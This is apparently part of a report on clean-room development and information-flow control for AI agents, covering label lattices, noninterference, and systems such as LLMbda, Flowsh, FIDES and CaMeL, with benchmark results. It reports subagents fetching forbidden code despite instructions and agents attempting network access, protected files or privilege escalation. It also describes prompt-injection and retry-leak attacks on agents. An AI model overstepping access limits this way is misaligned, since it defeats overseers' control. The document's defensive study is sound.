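Chardet is one program, rewritten by one model under the direction of someone who wanted the result to look independent. *RECREATIONWORLD* (2026), from Alibaba, is a larger test. In each of its 250 tasks, an agent gets a running application or website and must build its own version. For desktop and Android applications, the researchers hide the source code, so the agent has to learn what the program does by using it.

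The applications are open source, so the models may have seen their code in training. To check for copying, the researchers compared four models' code with the original code on the four platforms where the source was hidden. They removed comments, standard framework code and common syntax, then counted identical lines. The table shows the number of matching lines per 10,000 lines of the original program.

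| Platform | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | 1.4 | 173 |
| macOS | 6 | 319 |
| Windows | 8.8 | 138 |
| Android | 4.4 | 187 |

The highest overlaps were mostly short, routine pieces of code and a few isolated fragments of the programs' own logic. This is good evidence that the agents did not reproduce whole programs from memory.

Measuring overlap against the length of the original program makes it look smaller, because the recreated programs were much shorter, with a median length about 17 percent of the original's. If a program of that relative length had the highest overlap, 319 matching lines per 10,000 original lines, those lines would make up about 19 percent of the new program. At the Windows median, matching lines would make up only about half a percent.

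The audit also counts only identical lines, so, as the researchers acknowledge, it can't detect remembered code if the agent has renamed the variables or reorganised the logic. The study didn't include a model that had never seen the originals, so its results can't show how much the agents' training helped them. For a trade secret, it would matter more whether the agents had remembered a method or a setting, and counting matching lines can't show that.

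### Whether a deployer can check the training data

The Sedona Conference allows AI tools in a clean room only if they have not been trained on the protected information. A deployer should assume that a leading model has been trained on public code like chardet and so does not meet this condition. Reed Smith asks whether such a model can ever count as a clean team, a question no court has yet answered (*Clean room coding in the age of AI*).

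For other material, the condition is difficult to check. Hatta points out that even if a provider published its training data, outsiders could not confirm from this alone that the data had produced the model. Asking the model about the material, as Blanchard did, can show that it was in the training data. But if the model can't describe the material, this proves little, because a different question may elicit more.

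Dates are more useful, because a model that the provider finished training before client A wrote its price plan can't have learned the plan in training. The advisory firm would need to record which version of the model it used, keep using that version, and have a contract that stops the provider from training later versions on the firm's documents. It would also need to turn off any memory of past conversations, which can bring in newer information without training.

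This doesn't work for a secret that is older than the model. A company may not know about every leak, so it can't be sure that a provider never collected its secret. For example, models released after March 2026 may have been trained on Claude Code's source. Without a formal guarantee about the training data, the deployer has to rely on the provider's word.

### Permissions instead of instructions

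Deployers have much more control over what an agent reads while it works, but instructions alone can't enforce it. Blanchard's instruction was clear, and the subagents still fetched the old code to answer their questions. *RECREATIONWORLD* found similar behaviour on a larger scale. Its agents repeatedly ran commands to reach outside networks or protected files, and some tried to inspect the installed application or gain extra privileges. The researchers counted attempts, not successes, and don't claim that the agents meant to cheat. They conclude that a fair test "cannot rely on prompt compliance alone".

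A clean room should enforce its boundary through file, network and tool permissions, so that forbidden requests fail however the agent behaves. In *RECREATIONWORLD*, each agent runs under its own restricted user account, which can't open the protected files. On macOS and Windows, a firewall blocks all network traffic except what the researchers allow. Isolation is weaker on Android, because an agent might in principle recover code from the installed application, and the researchers have not yet confirmed that all network traffic is blocked.

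For chardet, these controls would have meant running Claude under an account that couldn't open the old folder, blocking the old repository on GitHub, and removing any tool that could fetch it another way. Every subagent would have needed the same limits. Approving each action by hand is less reliable because it depends on someone paying attention for days. Blanchard admits that he should have set stricter limits and didn't because he was concentrating on the rewrite.

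A restricted agent also needs a legitimate way to get answers. The subagents had a sensible question about how four old settings behaved. To answer it, Claude could have run the old program and watched its output, as it did in other sessions, or sent the question to a monitor, as a human clean team would. If the deployer provides neither option, the agent may guess or keep looking for a way around the restrictions.

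The advisory firm should give client B's agent an account that can't open client A's files, and remove any search tool that covers the whole firm. It should then test the boundary, as the Alibaba researchers do before each run. Someone uses the agent's account and tools to try to open a harmless test file stored alongside A's plan. If the file opens, the firm has to fix the permissions before the agent starts work for B.

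## Labelling secrets and tracking them through an agent

File permissions control which documents an agent can open, but not what it does with the contents. They are enough for client B's memo, because that work never requires client A's plan. But an agent that answers mail for a partner who deals with both clients has to read secrets to do its job, so it needs more than file permissions. Information-flow control handles such cases by restricting where the secrets, and anything derived from them, can go.

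### Labels, flows and joins

The basic theory comes from *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976), which separates the right to read information from the right to pass it on. In this model, every file, variable and user has a security class, or label. Information flows from one label to another whenever information under the first affects the value of information under the second. This is close to the definition of derivation, and it doesn't require copying.

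The relation "may flow to", written ⊑, determines which flows the system permits. If information may flow from P to Q and from Q to R, it must also be allowed to flow from P to R, because otherwise a program could bypass the restriction by sending the information through Q. Anything computed from two inputs gets the join of their labels, written ⊔, which is the least strict label to which both inputs may flow. Denning showed that a consistent set of labels with these properties forms a lattice, a mathematical structure in which any two labels have exactly one join.

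The smallest useful lattice has two labels, public and secret. Public information may flow to secret places but not the reverse, and the join of public and secret is secret. For a firm with many clients, it is more useful if each label is the set of people who may read the data. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob and Dan may read another. The join keeps only the people on both lists:

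{Alice, Bob, Carol} ⊔ {Bob, Dan} = {Bob}

A summary of the two documents may therefore go only to Bob. Alice can't have it because it may reflect the second document, and Dan can't because it may reflect the first. In this lattice, information may flow to a new label only if that label adds no readers. Labels range from the least strict, which allows everyone, to the strictest, which allows nobody.

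The join of two public labels is always public, however revealing the combination is. If an agent works out from public filings that client A will probably raise its prices, the conclusion is labelled public. This fits trade secret law, which permits independent development.

### One pass through the agent's loop

Microsoft describes three steps for an agent: label incoming data, carry the labels to everything derived from it, and check them before each tool call. Software outside the model does all three steps, so the result doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

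Suppose Ana, a partner at the advisory firm, asks an agent to deal with her mail. The agent's software keeps one label for the whole context and updates it whenever something new arrives.

| What enters the context | Who may read it | Who may read the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's request | Anyone | Anyone |
| A public filing | Anyone | Anyone |
| Client B's question about prices | Ana, B | Ana, B |
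| Client A's price plan | Ana, A | Ana |

The agent now drafts a reply to B. The software gives the draft the context's label, {Ana}, and checks whether the recipient is in that set. B is not, so the software blocks the reply or asks a person to review it. The agent can still show the draft to Ana. If the agent had answered B before opening A's plan, the label would have been {Ana, B} and the agent could have sent the reply.

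Tool calls need the same check because they send information to whoever runs the tool. If the agent searched the web for "price rises planned for March" after reading A's plan, the search company would receive a query that the plan had probably influenced. Messages between agents carry labels too, so a sub-agent's summary of a restricted file keeps the file's label.

### Why the whole context counts

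In an ordinary program, a tracker can often determine which inputs went into a result. A spreadsheet cell that adds two others, for example, depends only on those two. A language model computes every token from its full context, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes separating the influence of different inputs inside a model as an unsolved problem. The safe choice is therefore to label each output with the join of all the labels in the context.

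The label {Ana} is often stricter than it needs to be, because it means only that A's plan could have influenced the output. If Ana's agent had read the plan and then sent B the time of a meeting, the software would block the message even though the plan would almost certainly have made no difference to it.

The problem gets worse as the agent works, because a join can remove readers but never add any. If an agent reads fifty documents, each open to a different random 90 of a firm's 100 employees, then on average fewer than one employee would be allowed to read all fifty. Real access lists overlap much more, but a single restricted document is enough to shrink the set of allowed readers for everything the agent writes afterwards. After a while, nearly every output is too restricted to send, a problem known as label explosion.

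One response is to label smaller pieces of data. Microsoft's format can give each field of a tool result its own label, so a calendar entry could have a public time and a confidential note. The agent's software can then put the time in the context and hold back the note. This assumes the secret stays in its own field, and would fail if the meeting's existence were secret.

Other proposals try to identify which inputs matter, and *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) mentions two. Permissive information-flow analysis excludes unnecessary inputs so that they don't restrict the result. RTBAS predicts which inputs will influence the next output, sets the context's label from those, and removes inputs with stricter labels from the context.

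Both proposals assume that software can identify which inputs matter. Removing an input's text before the model writes is fairly safe, because the model can't use text it doesn't have. Removing only the label is riskier. The advisory firm's agent often recommends a price rise even without A's plan. A test of whether the agent could have given the same advice without the plan would therefore classify the plan as unnecessary, even though the plan makes that advice much more likely.

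### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced noninterference, the property that full information-flow control aims for. SRI, the research institute whose computer scientists developed the theory, explains that one part of a system does not interfere with another if none of the first part's actions can influence what the second later sees.

Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, in *Explicit Secrecy*, give a formal version for ordinary programs. Let O(*p*, *s*) be the output an observer sees when a program runs on public input *p* and secret *s*. The program satisfies noninterference if, for every *p* and every pair of secrets *s* and *s′*,

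O(*p*, *s*) = O(*p*, *s′*)

whenever both runs finish. The observer matters here. A's plan may change what Ana sees as much as it likes, provided it changes nothing that B sees.

This version doesn't work for a model that samples its answers. The probabilistic version, which Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, adapt to agents, compares probabilities instead. It requires that

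P(*y* | *p*, *s*) = P(*y* | *p*, *s′*)

for every output *y* that the observer can see. This is the exact opposite of derivation. The firm's exposed agent fails because A's plan makes it more likely to recommend a rise. Rerunning the agent can reveal such a failure but can't prove noninterference, which has to hold for every possible plan.

Labels achieve noninterference without measuring influence. They restrict B to outputs computed entirely from data B may read. The plan may have changed a draft labelled {Ana}, but B never receives that draft.

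### What taint tracking leaves out

Many security tools aim for a weaker property. A taint tracker marks secret data and follows the mark when a program copies the data or calculates with it, which Denning calls an explicit flow. It ignores implicit flows, where the secret determines which instructions the program runs. In this short program, *h* is secret and *l* is public:

if *h* = 0 then *l* := 1 else *l* := 2; output *l*

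The program never copies *h* into *l*, so a taint tracker leaves *l* unmarked. But anyone who sees the output learns whether *h* is 0.

Schoepe and colleagues define explicit secrecy to describe what taint trackers guarantee. For a simple language, a program satisfies it if, in every run, the executed assignments and outputs would leak nothing when treated as a fixed sequence. When *h* is 0, the program's sequence is "set *l* to 1, output *l*", which contains no secret. The program therefore satisfies explicit secrecy but not noninterference. A program can also satisfy noninterference but not explicit secrecy. For example, a program that outputs *h* if *h* is 0, and outputs 0 otherwise, always prints 0 and so reveals nothing, but it fails explicit secrecy because one of its runs copies *h* to the output.

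Developers accept the weaker property because control flow is hard to track, especially in languages where it is hard to predict what the branch not taken would have done. Taint trackers find many real leaks, but they are least reliable against malicious code, whose author can leak secrets through the flows they do not track. *We are Family* (Balliu, Schoepe and Sabelfeld) explores methods between taint tracking and full information-flow control.

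Implicit flows matter in the code around the model but not inside a model call, because the software gives the whole output a label that covers everything in the context. Suppose an agent writes and runs a program that sends B one standard letter if A's plan includes a price rise and a different one if it doesn't. Both letters are public documents, but B can learn about the plan from which one arrives. Garby and colleagues point out that FIDES, an earlier agent defence, gives the weaker kind of confidentiality guarantee.

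### Branches that never run

A system that tracks control flow can still miss an influence if it monitors only the instructions that run. Denning discusses an example from J. S. Fenton. In the version below, the variables *x* and *y* both start as false and public. The program has two conditional steps, and the tracker labels a variable secret if the program changes it inside a branch that depends on a secret.

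| Step | A plans a price rise | A does not |
|---|---|---|
| If A does not plan a rise, set *x* to true | Skipped: *x* is false and public | *x* is true and secret |
| If *x* is false, set *y* to true | *y* is true and public | Skipped: *y* is false and public |

In both cases *y* ends up public, and it is true exactly when A plans a rise. In the left-hand column, the unchanged value of *x* reveals something, but the tracker left its label alone because no assignment to it ran. Garby and colleagues found this flaw in CaMeL, an agent defence in which a model writes a program and an interpreter runs it while tracking labels. Their version of the program emails an attacker if a customer's bank balance is above a threshold.

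Denning's remedy is to analyse the program before it runs and insert an instruction that makes *x* secret even if the program skips the assignment. This requires seeing the code in advance, which is harder when a model writes new code as it goes. Garby and colleagues instead use a rule from Austin and Flanagan, which stops any program that tries to change a public variable inside a branch that depends on a secret. The rule would stop the program in the right-hand column at the first step.

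Stopping also leaks information, because B could infer from the missing reply that A is not planning a rise. One such leak reveals at most one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question, and most systems tolerate that. Repeated leaks are more dangerous, and they are possible in CaMeL because its interpreter runs inside an ordinary loop that retries after a failure without tracking labels. An attacker could use each attempt to ask a different question about the secret and note whether the policy blocked it. Four attempts would be enough to find a whole-number percentage between 0 and 15.

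Denning described an early form of this attack in 1976. A program that knows a confidential number could deliberately break the security rules that many times, and an accomplice could count the violations in the system's log. The advisory firm should therefore treat its record of blocked messages as secret too. Changing a label can also leak information. If a file vanishes from someone's folder when its label becomes stricter, that person learns that something confidential was added to it.

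### LLMbda: a language with a proof

Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, to prevent these leaks. It extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language in which programs consist of functions. An LLMbda program can send a message to a model, sample the reply and run the reply as code. Each conversation's label is at least as strict as the label of every message the program has sent in it. The reply gets the conversation's label, and so does everything that code in the reply computes.

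Two commands let a program keep conversations apart. The `fork` command makes a temporary copy of the conversation, uses it for one task and then returns to the original. The `clear` command empties the conversation. In one example, a program gives the model detailed instructions for finding postcodes, then forks the conversation for each of three addresses so that no address can affect the answer for another. A program could also read A's plan in a fork. The fork's answer would keep the plan's label, but the main conversation would acquire that label only if the program added the answer to it.

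The main theorem is that every LLMbda program, including any that runs code written by the model, satisfies a form of probabilistic noninterference. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified the proof. The verified interpreter is also the software that calls the model, so the proof applies to the code that runs.

The guarantee is "termination-insensitive", meaning that a secret may influence whether a run finishes. A run that the policy stops counts as unfinished, so the probabilities of the finished outputs can add up to less than 1. Garby and colleagues call two sets of probabilities compatible if a third set, totalling at most 1, gives every output a probability at least as high as it has in either of the two.

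For example, suppose that under one price plan the agent recommends a rise in 50 percent of runs, recommends no rise in 30 percent and stops in 20 percent. Under another plan, the figures are 40, 40 and 20. The third set needs at least 50 percent for a rise and 40 percent for no rise. These total 90 percent, so the first two sets are compatible. The firm's original agent always finished, and it recommended a rise in 50 percent of runs without the plan and 80 percent with it. The third set would need at least 80 percent for a rise and 50 percent for no rise, which is impossible because they total 130 percent. No LLMbda program could behave like this towards B if A's plan had the correct label.

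To prove the theorem, Garby and colleagues imagine a second version of each program. It skips every calculation that involves data the observer isn't allowed to see and uses an empty value instead, so it behaves the same whatever the secret is. A secret calculation can never stop it, so it produces each visible output at least as often as the real program does. This version can therefore serve as the third set for any two secrets.

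The two sets of probabilities can differ by at most the average chance that a run doesn't finish. If the agent always finishes, the secret has no effect on what the observer sees. But an agent that always finishes under one plan and never finishes under another also satisfies the theorem, and anyone waiting for its memo could tell the plans apart.

The proof has other limits. It treats the model as a fixed probability distribution over replies, given the conversation. That assumption would be false if the provider stored memories from one conversation and used them in the next. The proof also assumes that all data sources are inside the program, which the authors list as a limitation. It covers the content of outputs but not their timing.

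### LLMbda on banking tasks

Such strict tracking might make an agent useless, so Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori in LLMbda to test. They used the banking part of AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides hostile instructions in the data that agents read. It has 16 banking tasks and nine attacks for each, and they ran every combination three times.

Randori avoids the retry leak by writing a program for the task and testing it on an invented bank account, where failures and retries reveal nothing about the user's real account. It then runs only the finished program on the real account.

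| System | Tasks completed with GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed with MiMo-v2.5 | Successful attacks, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | 36 of 48 | 31 of 48 | 2 of 864 |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 32 of 48 | 34 of 48 | 5 of 622 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 18 of 48 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 588 |

With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed half as many tasks as Randori when CaMeL's policy checks were on. The comparison is not quite fair, because Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies. The samples are also small, with margins of error of around 20 percentage points. About two thirds of the attacks needed the agent to use a tool that the task didn't call for, and a program written before the agent reads any hostile data generally resists those attacks even without labels.

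Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task, reading a file and making the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents. Randori is allowed to mark untrusted data as trusted when a task seems to require it, and it did so here. Without that permission, the attack failed, but the agent completed fewer tasks (26 instead of 31 with MiMo-v2.5).

These results show that an agent can do useful work under strict tracking. They provide little evidence about confidential advice, because the benchmark tests whether an attacker can misuse an account, not whether one client's secrets influence what another client receives. The evidence about that influence comes from the theorem. Garby and colleagues also proved that marking untrusted data as trusted doesn't weaken the protection of secrets.

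### Labels for shell commands and files

Many agents work through a shell, a program that runs typed commands. One command can start other programs, read dozens of files and contact a server, but only what the command prints enters the model's context. An agent could copy A's plan into `notes.txt` without printing any of it, and a system that tracked only the context would then give the file too weak a label.

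Flowsh, which Kim and colleagues developed largely at Microsoft, tracks labels through such commands. It runs each command in a sandbox, a closed environment with limited access to the rest of the computer. A monitor in the operating system records every file the command opens, and all network traffic passes through a program that notes which servers it contacts. The command's label is the join of four things:

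context ⊔ command arguments ⊔ files opened ⊔ servers contacted

Flowsh gives this label to whatever the command prints and to every file it creates or changes. It stores the label with the file, so an agent that opened `notes.txt` a week later in a new conversation would inherit the plan's restriction. When the command finishes, Flowsh checks the file changes against the policy before applying them. It checks network requests before sending them, because it can't take back a message that a server has received.

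This tracking is deliberately cautious. If a command opens a file, Flowsh assumes it read the whole file. If a command writes a file and then reads a secret, the file it wrote gets the secret's label too. If the monitor loses track of what a command opened, the command gets the strictest label.

Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks and the 89 programming tasks in Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark, running each task three times. In the first test, Flowsh requested approval for every action it couldn't show to be safe, and a simulated approver always made the right decision. The table compares Flowsh with a permissive sandbox and a simpler system that tracks labels only in the agent's context.

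| System | Office tasks completed | Approvals per completed task | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Approvals per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 |
| Context labels only | 60.8% | 1.8 | 67.8% | 9.4 |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 |

Flowsh required far fewer approvals than the permissive sandbox and completed somewhat fewer tasks. Real approvers are less careful than the simulated one. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users approve about 93 percent of its coding agent's permission requests. With tracking, each shell command took 0.4 to 1 second, compared with less than 0.1 second in the permissive sandbox, and whole tasks took 17 to 34 percent longer.

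In a second test, with nobody available to approve anything, Flowsh blocked all 40 attacks that reached a model, while all 51 attacks succeeded against the permissive sandbox. But Flowsh completed only 58.8 percent of the office tasks, and the failures show the drawback of joining labels. It completed only 6 of the 27 runs of tasks that combined untrusted with confidential data, but all 24 of the other runs.

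The policy in these tests would not have protected client A. It blocked a network request only if the command's label was untrusted and the destination wasn't allowed to read the data. If everything the agent had read was trusted, the agent could send confidential data anywhere. This exception makes sense as a defence against prompt injection, because an agent that has read only trusted data is unlikely to be following an attacker's instructions. But A's plan and B's documents could both be trusted files from the firm's own system, and Flowsh would then let the agent send B a memo based on both. Microsoft's sample policy for posting messages to Teams has the same exception. Kim and colleagues note that a deployer can remove the exception from Flowsh, but they expect this to increase approval requests and did not measure by how much.

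### Where labels come from

None of these systems can detect on its own that a document is secret. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts the labels and the software that carries them among the parts of an agent that must be correct for any guarantee to hold.

The best source of labels is usually the system that stores the data, because it already has access lists. For an email, the natural set of permitted readers is the sender and recipients. Microsoft worked with GitHub so that GitHub's server for agents labels files from private repositories as private and files from public ones as public. For services that provide no labels, Microsoft offers a gateway, a program between the agent and the service, where a developer writes labelling rules for each tool. A cruder option is to label as private anything returned by a tool that requires a login.

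Labels based on access lists repeat any mistakes in those lists. If everyone at the advisory firm can open A's plan because of an old sharing setting, the label will let the agent show the plan to the team that works for B. Labels can also be too broad. Flowsh gives all data from one server the same label, so it can't distinguish a public GitHub project from a private one.

If nobody labels a secret, its protection depends on the system's default. LLMbda treats unlabelled data as public and trusted, so an unlabelled copy of A's plan could influence a memo to B without violating the theorem, which protects only labelled data. A sample configuration for Flowsh is safer because it treats an unlabelled file as untrusted and readable only by the user. However, this also prevents the agent from freely sharing harmless files until someone labels them.

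Some secrets are not in a file that can be labelled. In Flowsh's sample configuration, an agent's context starts as trusted and public. If a partner who has read A's plan tells the agent to "look hard at pricing" for B, Flowsh would treat that instruction as public. The firm could label each instruction with everything its author has read, but then a partner who had advised A could never brief an agent for B, the same rule a human clean room imposes. Anything a model learned in training also reaches its outputs without a label.

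Correcting a wrong label may not repair the damage. Suppose the firm discovers in April that A's plan has been marked as readable by everyone since January. Any file that an agent has written from the plan since then has a label that is too weak, and a label that lists only permitted readers doesn't show which documents the file came from. Flowsh accepts any kind of label for which someone has defined a join and a strictest value, so the firm could use labels that also list the source documents. It could then find every labelled file that might derive from the plan and correct its label, but it couldn't take back a memo that B had already received.

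## Keeping secret and clean work in separate contexts

Labels can stop an agent that has read client A's plan from sending a memo to client B, but they can't make the memo independent of the plan. To write something B may receive, the agent needs a context that has never contained the plan. Financial firms had the same problem with human analysts, and in 1989 two computer scientists turned the firms' solution into precise rules.

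### The Chinese wall

A Chinese wall, which many law firms now call an ethical wall, keeps staff who know one client's secrets away from work for its competitors. Brewer and Nash's *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* describes a computer system that enforces one. The system groups files by client and competing clients into classes, such as banks or oil companies. A new analyst may open any client's files. Once the analyst has opened Oil Company A's files, the system refuses access to Oil Company B's but still allows access to a bank's. Permission depends on what the analyst has already read, so the system has to record every access.

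Under this reading rule, a firm also needs at least five analysts to cover a class of five competing companies, and sometimes more. For example, if five analysts each cover a different car maker but have all opened Oil Company A's files, none of them can open Oil Company B's.

Brewer and Nash's second rule lets an analyst write to a client's files only if the analyst can't read identifiable information about any other client. Suppose one analyst can read the files of Oil Company A and a bank, and another can read those of Oil Company B and the same bank. Both have followed the reading rule, but without the second rule, the first analyst could copy Oil Company A's figures into the bank's files, where the second analyst could read them. Brewer and Nash proved that the second rule keeps identifiable information within its own client's files.

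The writing rule matters more for the advisory firm. The reading rule keeps A's plan only from people who work for A's competitors, but the plan may also be secret from A's suppliers and its bank. Under the writing rule, nobody who can read A's files can write for any other client.

Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, objected that this makes the system almost useless, because an analyst who has read two clients' files can't write anything. His solution was to apply the rule to each login session instead of each person. Jane may work for both a bank and an oil company, but when she logs in to work for the bank, her programs can use only the bank's files and public information. Sandhu trusts Jane not to carry secrets from one session to another, since she could always reveal them by telephone, but he doesn't trust her software in the same way.

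Sandhu's scheme suits an agent better than it suits Jane, who still remembers the oil company's secrets when she works for the bank. An agent's session can start with an empty context, so one model could serve five competing clients in five sessions. But Sandhu adds that a user who has learned a company's secrets elsewhere must start with a label that reflects this. The same should apply to an agent, because a new session is clean only if everything it loads at the start is clean.

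### One session per client

For client B's memo, the firm needs only a session that can open B's documents and public filings. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) gives a similar example of a policy developers want, in which each customer has a separate sub-agent with access only to that customer's data. The paper argues that ordinary sandboxes are too coarse for this because they set limits for the whole agent rather than for each part of its work.

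Their system, ELBA, builds such limits into a programming language. The agent acts by writing Haskell programs, and the developer specifies which operations they may use. Before a program runs, a type checker rejects it if it uses a forbidden operation. Any sub-agent the program starts gets the same limits or stricter ones.

Separate sessions aren't enough for the agent that handles Ana's mail, because she deals with both clients. An earlier approach was to give the agent only the data each task needs. In *AirGapAgent* (2024), a language model called the minimiser selects the relevant personal data, and a second model uses the selection to talk to outsiders. In tests on invented users, the system scored about 90 percent on both usefulness and privacy, even when an outsider tried to trick it into revealing more. The same attacks cut an ordinary agent's privacy score by about 50 percent.

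The paper leaves open whether a minimiser that is a language model can provide meaningful guarantees. Such a minimiser is also a weak defence against influence, because it reads everything. It could choose documents for B's agent because of A's plan, like a partner who picks an analyst's report for that reason. The firm can avoid this by having ordinary software select documents by client and access list, without reading their contents.

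### Planning without reading

Willison (2023) proposed a different division in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. He wanted an assistant that could act on his email without obeying a message that told it to delete his mailbox. In his pattern, a privileged model can use tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. An ordinary program passes work between them.

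Suppose Ana asks for a summary of client A's latest email. The privileged model, which acts as the planner, requests the email. The program fetches it, stores it as EMAIL1 and gives the planner only that name. The planner then calls the quarantined model to summarise EMAIL1, and the program stores the output as SUMMARY1. The planner instructs the program to send SUMMARY1 to Ana, and the program inserts the text.

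The planner has read only Ana's request and two names, so the email's contents can't influence its choice of steps. But the summary does derive from the email, so if the planner chose a step that sends SUMMARY1 to client B, the program would need to check the summary's label and block that step.

In CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025), the planner writes a complete program before the agent reads any data. Each value in the program carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it (Girrens and Wang, 2026, *SPA*). Before each tool call, CaMeL checks these records against a policy for that tool. The policies can be detailed, such as requiring a payment's account number to come from a trusted source, but someone has to write a correct one for every tool.

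Writing the program first limits what the agent can do. If Ana says "do whatever A's email asks", the planner can't list the steps, because it doesn't know what the email contains.

### FIDES: passing on data the planner can't see

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that lets the planner choose its next step as it goes. Like Willison's pattern, FIDES keeps data in named variables that the planner can pass to tools without reading. But it hides a result only if the result's label is stricter than the label of the planner's context. The planner can therefore read harmless parts of a result, such as an email's date, while the subject and body stay in variables.

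If the planner needs to know what a variable contains, it can inspect the variable, which adds the contents and their label to its context and so restricts what it can do afterwards. Or it can ask a quarantined model a question about the contents and specify the form of the answer, such as true or false, or one item from a fixed list. Constrained decoding enforces that form by preventing the model from writing anything outside it.

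Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if any of them requests a meeting. The planner fetches the emails into a variable and uses the quarantined model to check them for a request, restricting the model's output to true or false. The planner inspects only that output. If it is true, the planner uses the quarantined model to extract the date, time and participants into another variable, then passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

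Each answer's label includes its type, so a policy can treat a yes-or-no answer more leniently than free text. But even a short answer reveals something, and FIDES doesn't prevent implicit flows through the agent's choice of steps. Costa and colleagues accept this because strict noninterference would in effect forbid the agent from writing anything public after reading anything secret.

### Which tasks survive separation

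Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the planner can complete it without knowing what the data says. Let ⟦*t*⟧(*d*) be the set of action sequences that complete task *t* when the data is *d*. The task is data-independent if

⋂ ⟦*t*⟧(*d*) ≠ ∅, taken over all possible *d*

A task is data-independent if at least one sequence of actions completes it whatever the data contains. Sending three emails to a colleague is data-independent, and so is sending a summary of them if a quarantined model writes the summary. Creating an event only if an email requests one is data-dependent, because different emails require different actions.

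They classified all 97 tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark that Garby and colleagues used to test Randori. Their percentages correspond to 26 tasks that only need to pass data along, 51 that also need a quarantined model to read something, and 20 that are data-dependent. Only two of the 40 office tasks are data-dependent, compared with 16 of the 37 banking and messaging tasks. Banking tasks often tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions.

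For the advisory firm, the important question is whether a task depends on the particular data that the planner may not see.

| Task for Ana's agent | Do the right steps depend on A's secrets? | How a separated agent can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Forward A's plan to A's finance director | No | Pass the plan along in a variable |
| Send Ana a summary of A's plan | No | Have a quarantined model write the summary |
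| Advise B on prices | No | Use a new session with B's documents and public filings |
| Offer B a meeting when Ana is free, though her calendar contains confidential meetings with A | Yes | Ask a quarantined model which times are free, if the policy allows the answer out |

Advising B requires a lot of reading and judgement, but none of it involves A's plan, so separation removes nothing from that task that the firm is entitled to use. Separation is much harder with Ana's calendar, where a legitimate reply to B depends on confidential entries.

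### What the evaluations found

Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with a basic planner that reads every result directly. They used GPT-4o and averaged five runs. The policies blocked actions such as payments if untrusted text had entered the planner's context.

| Planner | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
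| FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policies halved the basic planner's average completion rate across the four settings, from 84 to 42 percent. Under the same policies, FIDES completed 50 percent, 8 percentage points more. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, the advantage grew to 16 points. FIDES did worse than the basic planner on travel, where the policies rarely hindered the basic planner and GPT-4o had trouble using variables. With o1, FIDES's travel score rose from 41 to 68 percent. No attack succeeded against either planner with the policies on.

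One of FIDES's successes also shows how much a planner can learn from what remains visible. The task was to change the user's password if there had been a suspicious payment. The payment's description was hidden in a variable, but the planner could see the amount, judged it suspicious, and changed the password. A confidential file's visible details can be just as revealing. If A's plan is in a file called "March price rise", a planner that sees the file name learns about the price rise even if the contents are hidden.

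*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that completion rates understate the benefit of these systems. Ordinary agents often ask a person to approve every important action, and labels make many of those approvals unnecessary, as they did in Flowsh. Kolluri and colleagues built PRUDENTIA on top of FIDES and gave its planner information about the labels and policies. The planner must explain why it needs to open a variable, and can ask the user to vouch for the contents. For example, if a harmless email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of each job separately.

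With the model o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1 percent of AgentDojo tasks without any approvals, compared with 50.1 percent for FIDES and 24.3 percent for a basic agent. With o4-mini, it needed about half as many approvals as FIDES but completed slightly fewer tasks overall (73.2 percent versus 75.7 percent). Kolluri and colleagues gave PRUDENTIA no similar way to request the general release of a confidential document, because whether release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation.

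SPA extends separation to agents that reuse results from earlier requests. Its planner writes one complete plan for each request, and a checker examines all the data flows, including those through branches and loops, before any tool runs. SPA stores each result separately from its label and its description. On later requests, the planner receives only the descriptions. If the plan uses a stored result, SPA retrieves it with its original label.

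Girrens and Wang tested SPA with a small model, GPT-5.4 nano. Turning on the label checks reduced task completion from 53.0 to 29.0 percent on AgentDojo, and from 62.5 to 35.3 percent on a version that splits each task into several requests. In most of the failures that the checks caused, SPA blocked untrusted data from an action that required trusted data.

Hiding the stored results from the planner reduced completion much less. Without the label checks, completion fell only from 65.9 to 62.5 percent when the results were hidden. This suggests that an agent can often reuse its earlier work without rereading it. But the description of each result includes the user's original request. If Ana had asked on Monday for a summary of "A's plan to raise prices in March", the planner could read those words on Tuesday while working for B.

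ELBA gives quarantined sub-agents more freedom than Willison's pattern. A sub-agent can keep using tools after reading restricted data, as long as its label permits each use. It then returns a sealed result that its parent can pass on unread. Zhou and colleagues tested ELBA and CaMeL with four models on AgentDojo's 21 messaging tasks. With policies on, ELBA completed 8 to 10 tasks, depending on the model, and CaMeL completed 4 to 6. ELBA took about three times as long, mainly because it calls models again as new data arrives.

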